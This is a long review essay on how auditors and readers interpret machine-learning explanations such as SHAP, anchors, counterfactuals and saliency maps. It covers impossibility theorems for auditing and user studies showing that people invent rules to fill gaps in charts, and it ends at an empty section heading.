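An anchor is a rule that describes a box of cases, such as "income above $40,000 and fewer than three loans", in which all or nearly all cases get the same decision. Yadav and colleagues show that, in the worst case, anchors give the auditor of a linear model no more information than the decisions alone, even though each anchor covers more cases than a counterfactual does.

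Suppose a model uses a single feature, and the auditor knows that it approves everyone whose payment score is above some threshold. The model approves an applicant who scores 60, and the anchor is the range from 60 to 80, meaning that the model would approve everyone in that range. This is true, but the auditor already knew it, because if 60 is above the threshold, so is every higher score. An anchor from 52 to 80 would have been useful, since it would have shown that the threshold is below 52. But the definition of an anchor doesn't require the range to extend below the applicant's score.

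More typical anchors did help. Yadav and colleagues trained linear models on census incomes, forest cover and credit defaults, placed a box of fixed size around each queried case, and gave the auditor up to 30 extra labelled points from each box. On the census data, the auditor reached a lower error with fewer than half as many queries. These boxes surrounded each case, so the reduction in queries depends on real anchors roughly surrounding the case too.

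For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the applicant's sex appears on the path, the tree uses it and the auditor can stop. If it doesn't, she changes the case so that it follows another branch. Showing that a tree never uses a feature may mean exploring the whole tree, so the number of queries needed in the worst case grows with the tree's size. Finding a feature that the tree does use is usually much quicker. In a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, this method took an average of 54 queries to discover that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing. The auditor had to know that the model was a tree and that the reported path was the one it had followed.

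### When the provider might be lying

These audits all trust the owner to answer queries from the model being audited. Yadav and colleagues concede that the auditor cannot detect an owner who answers every query from a different, more presentable model. They suggest handing the audited model to a trusted third party.

In a less extreme case, the owner has to give true decisions, perhaps because the auditor already has some on file, but can invent the explanations. The auditor can test an anchor by sampling cases from the box and counting how many get the stated decision. She needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to detect an error of size Δ in the anchor's stated precision. But if a feature changes the decision in a share Δ of pairs, she can detect that without explanations by testing on the order of 1/Δ random pairs. For a Δ of 1%, that is roughly 100 pairs compared with 10,000 samples, so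 a suspicious auditor would do better to ignore the anchors.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* considers auditors with even less power, who can't choose which cases to ask about. They might be loan applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Each explanation consists of a region around a case and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions in that region. Anchors and LIME give explanations of this form, but SHAP doesn't, because a SHAP chart has no region attached. The auditors want to know how many of the explanations are bad, meaning that the rule disagrees with the model on more than a tolerated share of the region.

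To check a rule, auditors need other people's cases from the same region. If a region contains 1% of all applicants, a pool of 10,000 will supply about 100 test cases. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the pool will probably supply none, and the provider could have made the rule up without being caught. The paper proves that the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. It also gives a procedure that succeeds with about that much data.

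Regions shrink quickly as features are added. With 20 independent features, a region that covers the middle half of applicants on each contains about one applicant in a million. A complicated model can also make regions small, because a simple rule will only fit it over a short distance. In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one label for the middle sphere and another for the inner and outer ones. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and less than one in 10²³ with 50.

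This doesn't contradict the one-query audit of a linear model, because that auditor knew the model's form, chose her own case and trusted the reply, none of which the pooled applicants can do. If they could submit invented applicants, they could test as many cases as they liked in a small region, but they would still have to know what real applicants in that region look like. The paper accepts that anchors may be auditable for tables with few features. Even when a group can verify that the rules match the model, an explanation can still mislead in some other way.

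### Correct attributions of a flexible model

Even an auditor who trusts the provider completely faces difficulties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who has correct attributions for one applicant and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one feature of that applicant, such as whether the score rises or falls with income, or whether it changes with age at all.

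Their theorem has conditions on the method, the baseline and the model.

- The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. And if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each attribution must depend only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
- The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the auditor is asking about.
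- The set of candidate models must be rich. Whatever the behaviour near the applicant, the set has to contain models that behave that way there and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these conditions, no rule for turning attributions into verdicts is guaranteed to beat guessing. Formally,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the behaviour in question, for the model on which it does worst. Specificity is the chance that it clears a model without the behaviour, again in the worst case. Suppose a rule has at least a 90% chance of flagging any model that responds to age near this applicant. Then the theorem implies that its chance of clearing some models that don't respond to age there is at most 10%, or arbitrarily close to 10%. In the worst case, the rule is therefore no better than flagging models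 at random with the same probability.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 50 and the average is 30, her value is +20. The score could be flat, rising or falling around her, because the scores of distant applicants can bring the average to 30 in each case. Conversely, two models that score her and everyone near her identically could give her values of +20 and −20 if they score distant applicants differently. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can construct such models for any applicant, feature and attribution, so the examples in which a bar misleads are not rare exceptions.

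They give the example of Liu and colleagues, who studied which eligibility rules for cancer trials affect patients' measured survival benefit and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect. The theorem implies that this inference is not guaranteed to hold unless more is known about the model.

The theorem does not rule out every inference. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. If the auditor asks only about extremely small changes, she can get a perfect answer from the gradient at the applicant's own position, but not from SHAP or integrated gradients, because they depend on distant cases.

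She can also leave attributions aside and query the model repeatedly, as long as she knows a limit L on how fast the score can change. A bump of height ε must then be at least 2ε/L wide, because the score has to climb up to ε and come down again. If she tries n random values within an interval of length δ, her chance of hitting the bump is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With a limit of 1, a bump of 1% and an interval of 5%, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give the auditor a 92% chance of at least one success. She needs far more queries when features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features at once, she needs roughly 20,000 queries to reach a 90% chance.

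This conclusion depends on the limit on how fast the model's output can change. Without that limit, the bump could be too narrow for any reasonable number of queries to find. The same limit doesn't help SHAP, because the theorem still holds when all the candidate models obey it.

### How simple does the model have to be?

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the set of candidate models that agree with both the observed prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set that agrees with the prediction. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best candidate in a set can match labels assigned at random. If the candidates can fit random labels as well after the explanation as before, the explanation has not limited what the auditor can believe about the audited model's other decisions.

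For linear models, a gradient is as informative as an explanation can be, since the prediction and the gradient together leave only one candidate. But suppose the auditor knows only that the model is nearly linear. The score might be 2x, or it might be 2x + 0.5 sin(1000x). These two models never differ by more than half a point, yet the slope of the first is always 2, while the slope of the second swings between −498 and 502. A gradient taken at one applicant would mostly measure the ripple. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are not informative about functions of this kind, however small the ripples are allowed to be. (LIME's line, fitted over a neighbourhood, would average out ripples as fine as these.)

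Other explanations follow the same pattern. SHAP and anchors are informative about shallow decision trees, but not about trees in general. Gradients are informative about polynomials if the auditor knows limits on their degree and coefficients, but not otherwise. Counterfactuals are informative if she knows a limit on how fast the score can change.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or for the explanation's stability nearby. This is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. The gradient of the rippled model still correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove. But it has no bearing on other cases, which is a serious limitation for auditors, whose questions are mostly about the whole model. The definition of an informative explanation, however, is lenient.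 It counts any reduction in complexity, so an informative explanation may still leave the auditor's question unanswered.

One proposal is that developers disclose limits on a model's depth or rate of change, or supply explanations that hold for a whole region of inputs. Unless an auditor can check such a disclosure, relying on it replaces an assumption about the model with one about the developer.

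### A feature with no SHAP value anywhere

Collecting SHAP values for every applicant may not avoid these problems. Even if age gets a value of zero for all of them, the model could still use age.

A model can depend on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero for every real case. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) used an optimisation program to construct such models. A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model scores applicants on age and debt, and only four kinds of applicant exist, all equally common. The scores in brackets are for combinations that no real applicant has.

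| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | (70) | 30 | (70) |
| Middle-aged | 40 | (40) | 40 |
| Old | (10) | 50 | (10) |

Among people with medium debt, the model scores the old 20 points higher than the young. The average score is 40. For an old applicant with medium debt, interventional SHAP averages the effect of learning her age before her debt and after it. If we learn her age first, the method pairs it with low, medium and high debt, and the expected score drops from 40 to 30. If we learn her debt first, the expected score stays at 40, then rises to 50 when we learn her age. Age gets −10 in one order and +10 in the other, which average to zero. The other three kinds of applicant also get exactly zero for age.

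The scores in brackets never affect a real decision, so whoever builds the model can set them to any values that cancel the effect of age.

The remedy is to compute SHAP values for the impossible applicants too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values the features can take, the model ignores that feature across all those combinations. They also prove versions for SHAP values that are small rather than zero, including one for KernelSHAP as people run it in practice. To break the links between features, the auditor shuffles each column of the data table separately before running the software. In the example, an old applicant with low debt now appears, with a SHAP value of −20 for age, and the average size of the SHAP values for age rises from 0 to 5.

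If shuffling a feature gives a small importance value, the auditor has good evidence that they can disregard the feature. A large value is harder to interpret, because shuffling can create combinations of features that no real person has, and the model may use the feature only in those cases.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

Most of these negative results show that a guarantee is missing, but not how often explanations mislead people about the models companies train. Trained models aren't a random sample of everything a neural network could represent, and explanations of them may be much more reliable than explanations of the models in the proofs.

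Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For a sample of cases, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it helped more than lowering it, and whether the output changed much. They then tried to predict these results from attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, a smoothed variant of them and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing. The image tests were harsh, since they treated each pixel as a feature and an auditor would rarely ask about one pixel.

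A theoretical result also shows that, for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at x = 1 between a quarter and a half of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline.

These findings seem to conflict with the simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which SHAP did well on average at identifying the direction of a feature's effect. But they inferred direction from how a feature's attribution changed as its value changed, while Bilodeau and colleagues used the attributions of a single case. An auditor with an ordinary model and many cases to compare is therefore in a better position than the theorem suggests, but still has no guarantee.

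The worst case deserves more weight when somebody has a reason to build it. A model like the one in the age and debt table is unlikely to arise by chance, but a lender that wanted to hide its use of age could build one if it knew the auditor would check average SHAP values.

### Knowing the model and knowing its mistakes

An auditor who understood a model perfectly might still be unable to tell where it goes wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the correct answer for each case, the model's answer, and the model's error, which is whether the two differ. A person has beliefs about all three, as well as intuitions about the task, such as that education tends to raise income.

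An explanation derived from the model alone can help people predict what the model will do. But once people can see the model's prediction for a case, the explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the correct answer or of the model's error unless they add intuitions of their own. This is because the explanation is computed from the model, so given the model and the case, it carries no further information about the correct answer.

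Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the link is right.

The proof assumes that the model's prediction is already the best it could give, so its explanation can't contain a useful signal that was left out of the prediction. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption. It is useful for auditing because it shows where a verdict about errors comes from. An auditor can learn from the model whether it uses race, but to learn whether it misdiagnoses some patients, she has to supply medical knowledge, and her verdict will be no better than that knowledge.

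An auditor's knowledge of which features should matter can be wrong even when it seems obvious. A model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. The hotels were all in Chicago, and people who invent a review are less likely to mention details such as a street or neighbourhood. Most people's intuition is that a city's name should be irrelevant, and an auditor who trusted that intuition would have reported a fault in a model that had found a real pattern, at least for that dataset.

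Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment on how intuitions affect people's use of explanations. They asked 242 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age and education. Each participant saw eight profiles, each with a prediction and the supposedly more important feature highlighted. There was no real model, so the researchers could make the predictions and explanations agree or clash with common sense.

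Their first hypothesis was that people without relevant intuitions would agree with the model more. They renamed the features "A" and "B" for 106 participants, who agreed with 71% of the predictions, compared with 54% for the 136 who saw the real names. The study's design caused part of this gap. Half of the predictions contradicted the intuition that education matters more than age, and only participants who saw the real names could reject them for that reason.

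The second hypothesis was that people with intuitions about the task would agree with the model more often when the explanation fitted those intuitions. The researchers tested this on the 70 participants who believed that education and age both raise income and that education matters more. If the model predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, for example, an explanation that highlighted her education fitted their beliefs, while one that highlighted her age did not. Across such profiles, agreement was 91% when the explanation fitted and 84% when it didn't. Since the predictions were identical, the difference must come from the explanation.

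When the prediction went against participants' intuitions, agreement fell to between 22% and 25%. These participants evidently judged the prediction mainly by what they already believed, and the explanation made a much smaller difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their theorems directly. The experiment also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether anyone's intuitions would have helped them catch a real mistake.

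## Why do readers fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions?

Readers could avoid many of these errors by admitting when a chart doesn't answer their question, but people seldom did so in Xuan and colleagues' interviews about Alex's credit score. The nine interviewees had all applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for Alex, one at a time, and tried to answer the same four questions from each, though no single explanation could answer all four. The questions were which three features had the biggest impact on his score, whether the current value of a certain feature raised or lowered it, whether a higher value would raise or lower it, and what he could change to score 50.

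The interviewees were generally right about what an explanation showed directly. When it didn't show the answer to a question, they made up a rule about how the chart worked and used it to derive one.

| Explanation | Question it can't answer | Rule people made up | People (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Would a higher value help? | A bar's sign and size show what changing the feature would do | 4 |
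| SHAP chart | What should Alex change? | The signs of the bars show which way to move the features | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most? | The features in the smallest set of changes | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Did the current value help or hurt? | A feature that has to rise must have lowered the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Would a higher value help? | Further changes keep having the same effect | 1 |
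| ICE curves | Which features mattered most? | Those with the steepest or largest curves | 9 |
| ICE curves | Did the current value help or hurt? | The curve's position at the current value shows this | 6 |

These rules are reasonable, and each gives the right answer in some cases, but they can also fail. A feature with a steep curve can have a SHAP value of zero, as age did for the applicant of average age. The nearest counterfactual may include a higher income for someone whose above-average income has already raised her score.

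Even one of the readings that the study accepts as correct depends on an assumption. To find out what Alex could change, all nine added up the effects shown on several ICE curves, which works only if the features don't interact. In the bank's second model, for example, utilisation counts only for people with low incomes. Dana's curves show that she would gain 40 points by cutting her utilisation to 20%, and 60 points by moving to a high income. Someone who adds these up will expect her to gain 100 points by doing both, but she would gain only 60.

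### What makes an explanation leaky

Xuan and colleagues borrowed the word "leaky" from software development. Programmers can usually use software without knowing how it works inside, but a "leaky abstraction" sometimes behaves in ways that make sense only to someone who knows the hidden details. Similarly, leaving details out of an explanation does no harm until readers have a question they can't answer without those details.

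Leakiness therefore depends on the reader's question as well as the chart. Alex's ICE curves are leaky for someone who wants to rank the features, but not for someone who wants to know whether paying more bills on time would help Alex. Cognitive biases may influence which rule a reader makes up to fill the gap.

The interviews may have encouraged people to invent answers, since an interviewer who asks which three features mattered most seems to imply that the chart can show this. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative effort in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims, such as giving as much information as the exchange requires. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that explanations are conversations and should follow the same maxims. A reader who assumes that they do will expect a chart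 to contain what she needs to answer the question that came with it. But the interview setting can't fully explain the invented answers. In the later trial with 316 people, "cannot tell from this explanation" was always one of the options, and participants without extra help chose it for fewer than a third of the questions to which it was the right answer.

People should invent fewer rules when an explanation shows them more detail, and *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In the study, 20 students thought aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. When the charts showed how much each attribute mattered and which label it favoured, all the students settled on the sensible strategy of adding up the bars. When the charts left out the direction, students followed three different strategies. Some supplied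 the missing directions from memory, some looked for similar wines among those they had already seen, and others made up rules about the importance scores alone, such as that the wine is of type 1 whenever vinegar taint matters more than alcohol. Rawshan and colleagues call this last strategy flawed because how much an attribute matters depends on its value.

### Why more explanations didn't help

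Xuan and colleagues first showed interviewees the three explanations separately, then put all three on one screen. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four questions, so anyone who had made a mistake only because they lacked information could have corrected it.

People tended to pick a favourite chart and use it for several questions. One person had ranked the features by their ICE curves, found that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that ICE curves show importance. A mistaken rule can easily pass this kind of check, since it may happen to give the right ranking for one applicant. Another person had decided from the peak of an ICE curve that Alex's number of loans was helping him, and felt surer of this because the counterfactual didn't require him to have more. A third couldn't see what the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart were for,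 so they ignored the chart and relied on the ICE curves.

The interviewees then questioned a chatbot that used a language model to choose and run a suitable explanation method for each question. They found the information they wanted more easily, but often kept their mistaken rules. One person studying Alex's SHAP chart was shown the global ranking and found it "very confusing" that the two differed. Another read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot answered people's questions correctly, but never pointed out that their own earlier answers had depended on a false rule.

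The study had only nine participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how often extra explanations fail. All nine had also answered the questions twice before using the chatbot, so their views may have been firmer than those of someone who used it from the start.

### Treating the model as an agent

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people may fill gaps in explanations of AI the same way they fill gaps in stories about one another. Folk concepts are the everyday categories people use to explain what somebody did.

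Suppose a self-driving car crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it was going too fast when it hit a bump that it couldn't have seen, and it left the road. A full account of the crash has several parts:

- what led the car to represent the world as it did (the sign, the camera and the debris);
- the representation itself (that the limit was 50 km/h);
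- causes that had nothing to do with the representation (the bump);
- a contrasting case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that common explanation methods supply only some of these parts, and that readers are likely to fill in the rest, often by imagining what they would have thought in the model's place. For example, suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican" without showing whether the model treats the word as a nationality or as a type of food. The reader has to guess, and her guess affects whether she expects "Indian" or "fish" to have the same effect. Other methods report which concepts a model has detected, but not which parts of the input it detected them in. If a method reports "whiskers" for a photograph of a cat, the reader will probably assume that the model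 detected the cat's whiskers, when it may have mistaken blades of grass for them.

This account would let designers use what a method leaves out to predict how readers are likely to misread it. But it is a conceptual analysis, and Jacovi and colleagues didn't test it on readers. They cite evidence that people readily attribute minds to things, including a 1944 experiment in which people described simple moving shapes as though they were human, and a 2021 study in which both computer-science students and people without that training attributed human-like thinking to AI. The interviews about Alex support the general claim that readers fill gaps, but most of the rules people made up were about how charts work, not what the model might be thinking. A table of six financial features may give readers less opportunity to imagine a mind than a photograph does.

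Jacovi and colleagues also define a successful explanation in a way that suits everyday understanding better than auditing. They say an explanation succeeds if it leaves the reader with beliefs that further observations of the model don't contradict, and they leave it to society or regulators to decide how hard to search for contradictions. An auditor who wrongly believes that a lending model ignores age could count as having received a successful explanation if she never checks an applicant over 60. Jacovi and colleagues expect readers who do find a contradiction to revise their beliefs. The case of the interviewee who ignored the SHAP chart suggests that readers may not always do so, although a second explanation, not the model's behaviour, contradicted that person's beliefs.

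### Expecting the model to see what we see

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical account in which people expect an AI to classify an image as they would themselves. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the areas they would have marked to justify each possible answer, then shift their expectation towards the answer whose areas match the map best.

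The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule. Let x be the image, e the saliency map and c a possible label. The reader's belief that the AI chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the labels on offer. P(c | x) is what the reader believed before seeing the map. The other term measures how well the map fits the label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)].

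Here s is the similarity between the map and the areas people would mark for c, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The constant λ controls how quickly the fit worsens as s falls. The exponential comes from a long-standing finding in psychology about how people generalise between similar things.

Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a flagpole beside it. Before seeing a map, you think there is an 80% chance that the AI answered "barn". The map highlights the pole, and its similarity is 0.9 to what you would mark for "flagpole" and 0.3 to what you would mark for "barn". If λ is 5, the map fits "flagpole" about 20 times as well as "barn", because exp(5 × 0.6) ≈ 20. Your odds shift from 4 to 1 in favour of "barn" to about 5 to 1 in favour of "flagpole", which is an 83% chance.

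To test the theory, the researchers used 89 images, 30 of which an image classifier had labelled correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels the AI had given each image. One group of 41 saw only the images, and the researchers used their answers as the prior beliefs. Another 46 also saw saliency maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people outlined the areas they thought mattered for the correct label and for the alternative, so the researchers could compare these areas with the maps.

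Without maps, participants predicted that the AI would be right 73% of the time, although it was right for only about a third of the images. The maps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points for the images the AI got wrong, and made them slightly worse for the images it got right. The theory's predictions of how well people would do on each image correlated at 0.86 with how well they actually did.

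That figure makes the theory look better than it is, because the theory's predictions start from the answers of people who saw no maps, and those answers alone would probably correlate with the answers of people who did. Comparing the full model with simpler versions is a better test. The full model made smaller errors than one that used only the prior beliefs, and it also did better than versions with a cruder measure of similarity or without the steady decline in influence. All of these comparisons were planned in advance. The theory also worked for both good and bad maps, including the 33 that made people's predictions worse.

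The claim that people project their own beliefs onto the AI has less support. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which people without explanations correctly predicted 85% of an AI's right answers but only 33% of its mistakes. With example images and saliency maps, the figures were 79% and 44%. Both experiments fit the idea that people expect the AI to think as they do, but they fit equally well with the idea that people expect it to be right. The two ideas lead to the same predictions because a person's own answer is normally their best guess at the correct one.

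*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI's performance relative to their own, which suggests that they don't see it simply as a copy of themselves. They also expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it isn't. This may help explain why readers generalise so freely from a few cases. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), which collected 19,000 such generalisations, points out that people have to generalise because they can't ask a model everything. It also describes how a model that is better than another on every question can do worse in practice if people misjudge which questions to give it.

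Yang, Folke and Shafto acknowledge that asking people to predict an AI's label for an image tests auditing only indirectly, and that they studied only saliency maps. If the theory also applies to auditing, a heat map will most easily reassure an auditor when it resembles the one she would have drawn, even if the model uses the wrong feature in the right part of the image, as a glaucoma detector might.

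### Settling for a good-enough answer

Readers may also never look for gaps, because they already have an answer that seems good enough. People have limited time and attention, so they stop at the first option that meets their standards instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon, who developed the idea of bounded rationality, called this satisficing.

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 119 people with experience in machine learning. They all examined a model that predicted from census data whether someone had a high income. One group had an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write the code for any explanation they wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts, either from SHAP or from a GAM (a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature). The other two had interactive tools, Microsoft's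 Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool.

Participants then answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove from the model if they had to. Two of the five options counted as correct. Two others were wrong but plausible, one because of how the charts looked and the other because of common beliefs about income. The fifth was simply wrong.

| Group | Minutes | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Simply wrong |
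|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Choosing at random | – | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Kaur and colleagues conclude that explanations made people satisfice, or settle for an answer that seemed good enough. They had hoped that interactive tools would encourage more careful thought, but people found that these took more effort than the charts and did no better with them. Experienced people satisficed too, though those who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the chart. In an exploratory analysis, people with more accurate answers tended to be less confident in them.

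People with explanations clearly did worse, but the results don't establish why. The group without ready-made explanations had to write code, so their longer times don't prove that they thought harder about each question. The wrong answers are ambiguous too. The last row of the table shows what we would expect from people who chose at random, and the groups with explanations came close to it. If they had been settling for plausible answers, we might expect the plausible-but-wrong column to be well above 40%, but it was only a little higher in three groups and slightly lower in the fourth. Some participants may have been satisficing while others guessed.

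Participants' comments give the satisficing account some support. People with charts said they understood the model very quickly and that it agreed with common sense. Their sense of understanding may come partly from the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) offers a more precise version of the account, which may be easier to test. It models a reader who chooses among several strategies for interpreting an explanation by weighing accuracy against time.

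### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ over what more effort would achieve. If readers go wrong because they stop too soon, time and good incentives should help. If an explanation doesn't show what they need to know, they could study it at length and still make up a false rule. The interviews support the second view, since people still made the errors in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes where they had to explain their reasoning for every answer. But none of these studies tested this more directly by paying some readers to think harder about the same chart. Kaur and colleagues suggest that bonuses for good performance might have improved their participants' results.

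The two accounts also differ on where the false beliefs come from. If people project their own views onto the model, their errors should reflect what they believe about the subject. If they invent rules about the chart, their errors should reflect how it looks, and people with quite different views should make the same ones. All nine interviewees read importance off the ICE curves, which has nothing to do with their beliefs about credit. Kaur and colleagues used two kinds of plausible wrong answer that separate these sources fairly well, and they report that people mostly chose the kind that fitted the chart's appearance. However, both studies used tables of data, and few people have firm ideas about what a model should do with those. Projection may matter more for images, because most people know where they would look in a photograph to recognise a barn.

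Finally, the accounts differ over whether a fuller explanation would help. Jacovi and colleagues expect it would if it supplied the missing parts of the story. Their prediction remains untested. Neither the three explanations on one screen nor the interactive tools brought an improvement, but nobody designed those displays to show what the model had represented or what had caused the representation.

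Readers can also misread an explanation that has no gaps. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) asked people to rate how important words were to a model, with each word's importance shown directly on the text. Their ratings were still affected by word length, sentence length, and how many explanations they had already seen. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used different texts and again found that word length affected ratings, as did capital letters and a text's position in the series. These effects appeared even when the importance values were random. Readers misjudged importance even though the display showed it to them and they had no need to make up a rule, so knowing exactly how an explanation works may not be enough to read it correctly.

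## How often do lay readers and experts misread correct explanations, and how confident are they?

In one experiment, lay readers noticed only about a quarter of the time that a correct explanation left out the answer to a question. Data scientists know more about how models go wrong, but most of those in a 2020 study couldn't accurately describe what standard charts showed. Both groups tended to be more confident than their answers justified.

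### Noticing that an answer is missing

To measure misreading, researchers need explanations they know to be correct, since a false belief might otherwise come from a faulty explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?*, therefore used two models simple enough to print in full: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, and a small decision tree. Both predicted whether someone's risk of a chronic disease was high or low, using measurements such as glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age.

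The 200 participants were online workers in the UK. Each of them saw four explanations of one of the models:

- a feature-importance chart, with a bar for how much the model relies on each measurement overall;
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the others stay fixed;
- a counterfactual, such as that a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29;
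- the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a tree diagram.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false. The other was about something the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the importance chart, this statement might be that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The bars had no signs, so they didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.

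| Explanation | Right about what it shows | Right about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

For the last column, Xuan and colleagues state an exact rate only for counterfactuals. The other three rates are estimates calculated from their regression coefficients.

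Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Participants did worse than this on missing information for three of the four explanations, because they avoided the answer "cannot infer". It was correct for four of the eight statements, but on average they chose it for 1.9, so they would have recognised fewer than half of the gaps even if they had always used it in the right place. If the estimates in the table are about right, they were only slightly more likely to choose it when it was correct (roughly 27% of statements) than when it was wrong (roughly 19%).

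Participants drew some of the same false conclusions that Alex's interviewees later did. They tended to think that the two measurements in a counterfactual, or on a decision surface, were the most influential. The researchers had picked the two measurements for the decision surface at random from those the model used, so being shown there did not mean a measurement was especially important.

The quiz format may have exaggerated people's errors. Someone taking a quiz expects the questions to have answers, and may see "cannot infer" as giving up. But the format may also have helped people, because that option was on the screen every time. An auditor studying a chart gets no such reminder that the chart may not contain the answer.

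Some of the marking is also debatable. One statement about the decision tree was that blood pressure had the most impact on a certain person's result. The study counts this as impossible to infer because a tree diagram doesn't display importance. But the full tree shows everything the model does, so a reader could work out the answer under some definitions of impact. This objection doesn't apply to the importance chart, which contains no information about the direction of an effect.

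The main result from 2023 held up in the 2026 trial, where participants without extra help also missed most of the gaps. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi worked on both the 2023 study and the interviews about Alex, so a test by another team with its own questions would be more convincing than the agreement between those two.

### Do clearer explanations mislead more?

In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants rated the importance chart and the decision surface as the easiest explanations to understand. They were best at understanding what these two showed, but also worst at recognising what they left out. Participants understood counterfactuals less well, but drew fewer unsupported conclusions from them.

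If this is right, designers who make an explanation clearer would also make it more misleading. But confusion could produce the same pattern. A reader who can't follow a counterfactual at all may answer "cannot infer" to both statements and get only one right. A group of such readers would therefore score lower on what the explanation shows and higher on what it leaves out, even if none of them had recognised its limits.

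Participants who understood the explanations well and those who understood them poorly showed no statistically significant differences in noticing gaps. This also counts against the idea that understanding itself misleads, because the participants who understood best should then have been the worst at noticing gaps. The two skills seem to be largely separate, so showing that a reader can read a chart doesn't establish that she can recognize the limits of what it shows.

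Similarly, participants understood what the explanations showed about equally well for both models, but were less likely to notice gaps when the model was a decision tree than when it was a regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread models that look easy to understand. The tree used three measurements and the regression used seven, so readers of the tree may have felt they had seen everything. However, some of the statements also differed between the models, which could account for part of the difference in results.

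### Confidence in the wrong answers

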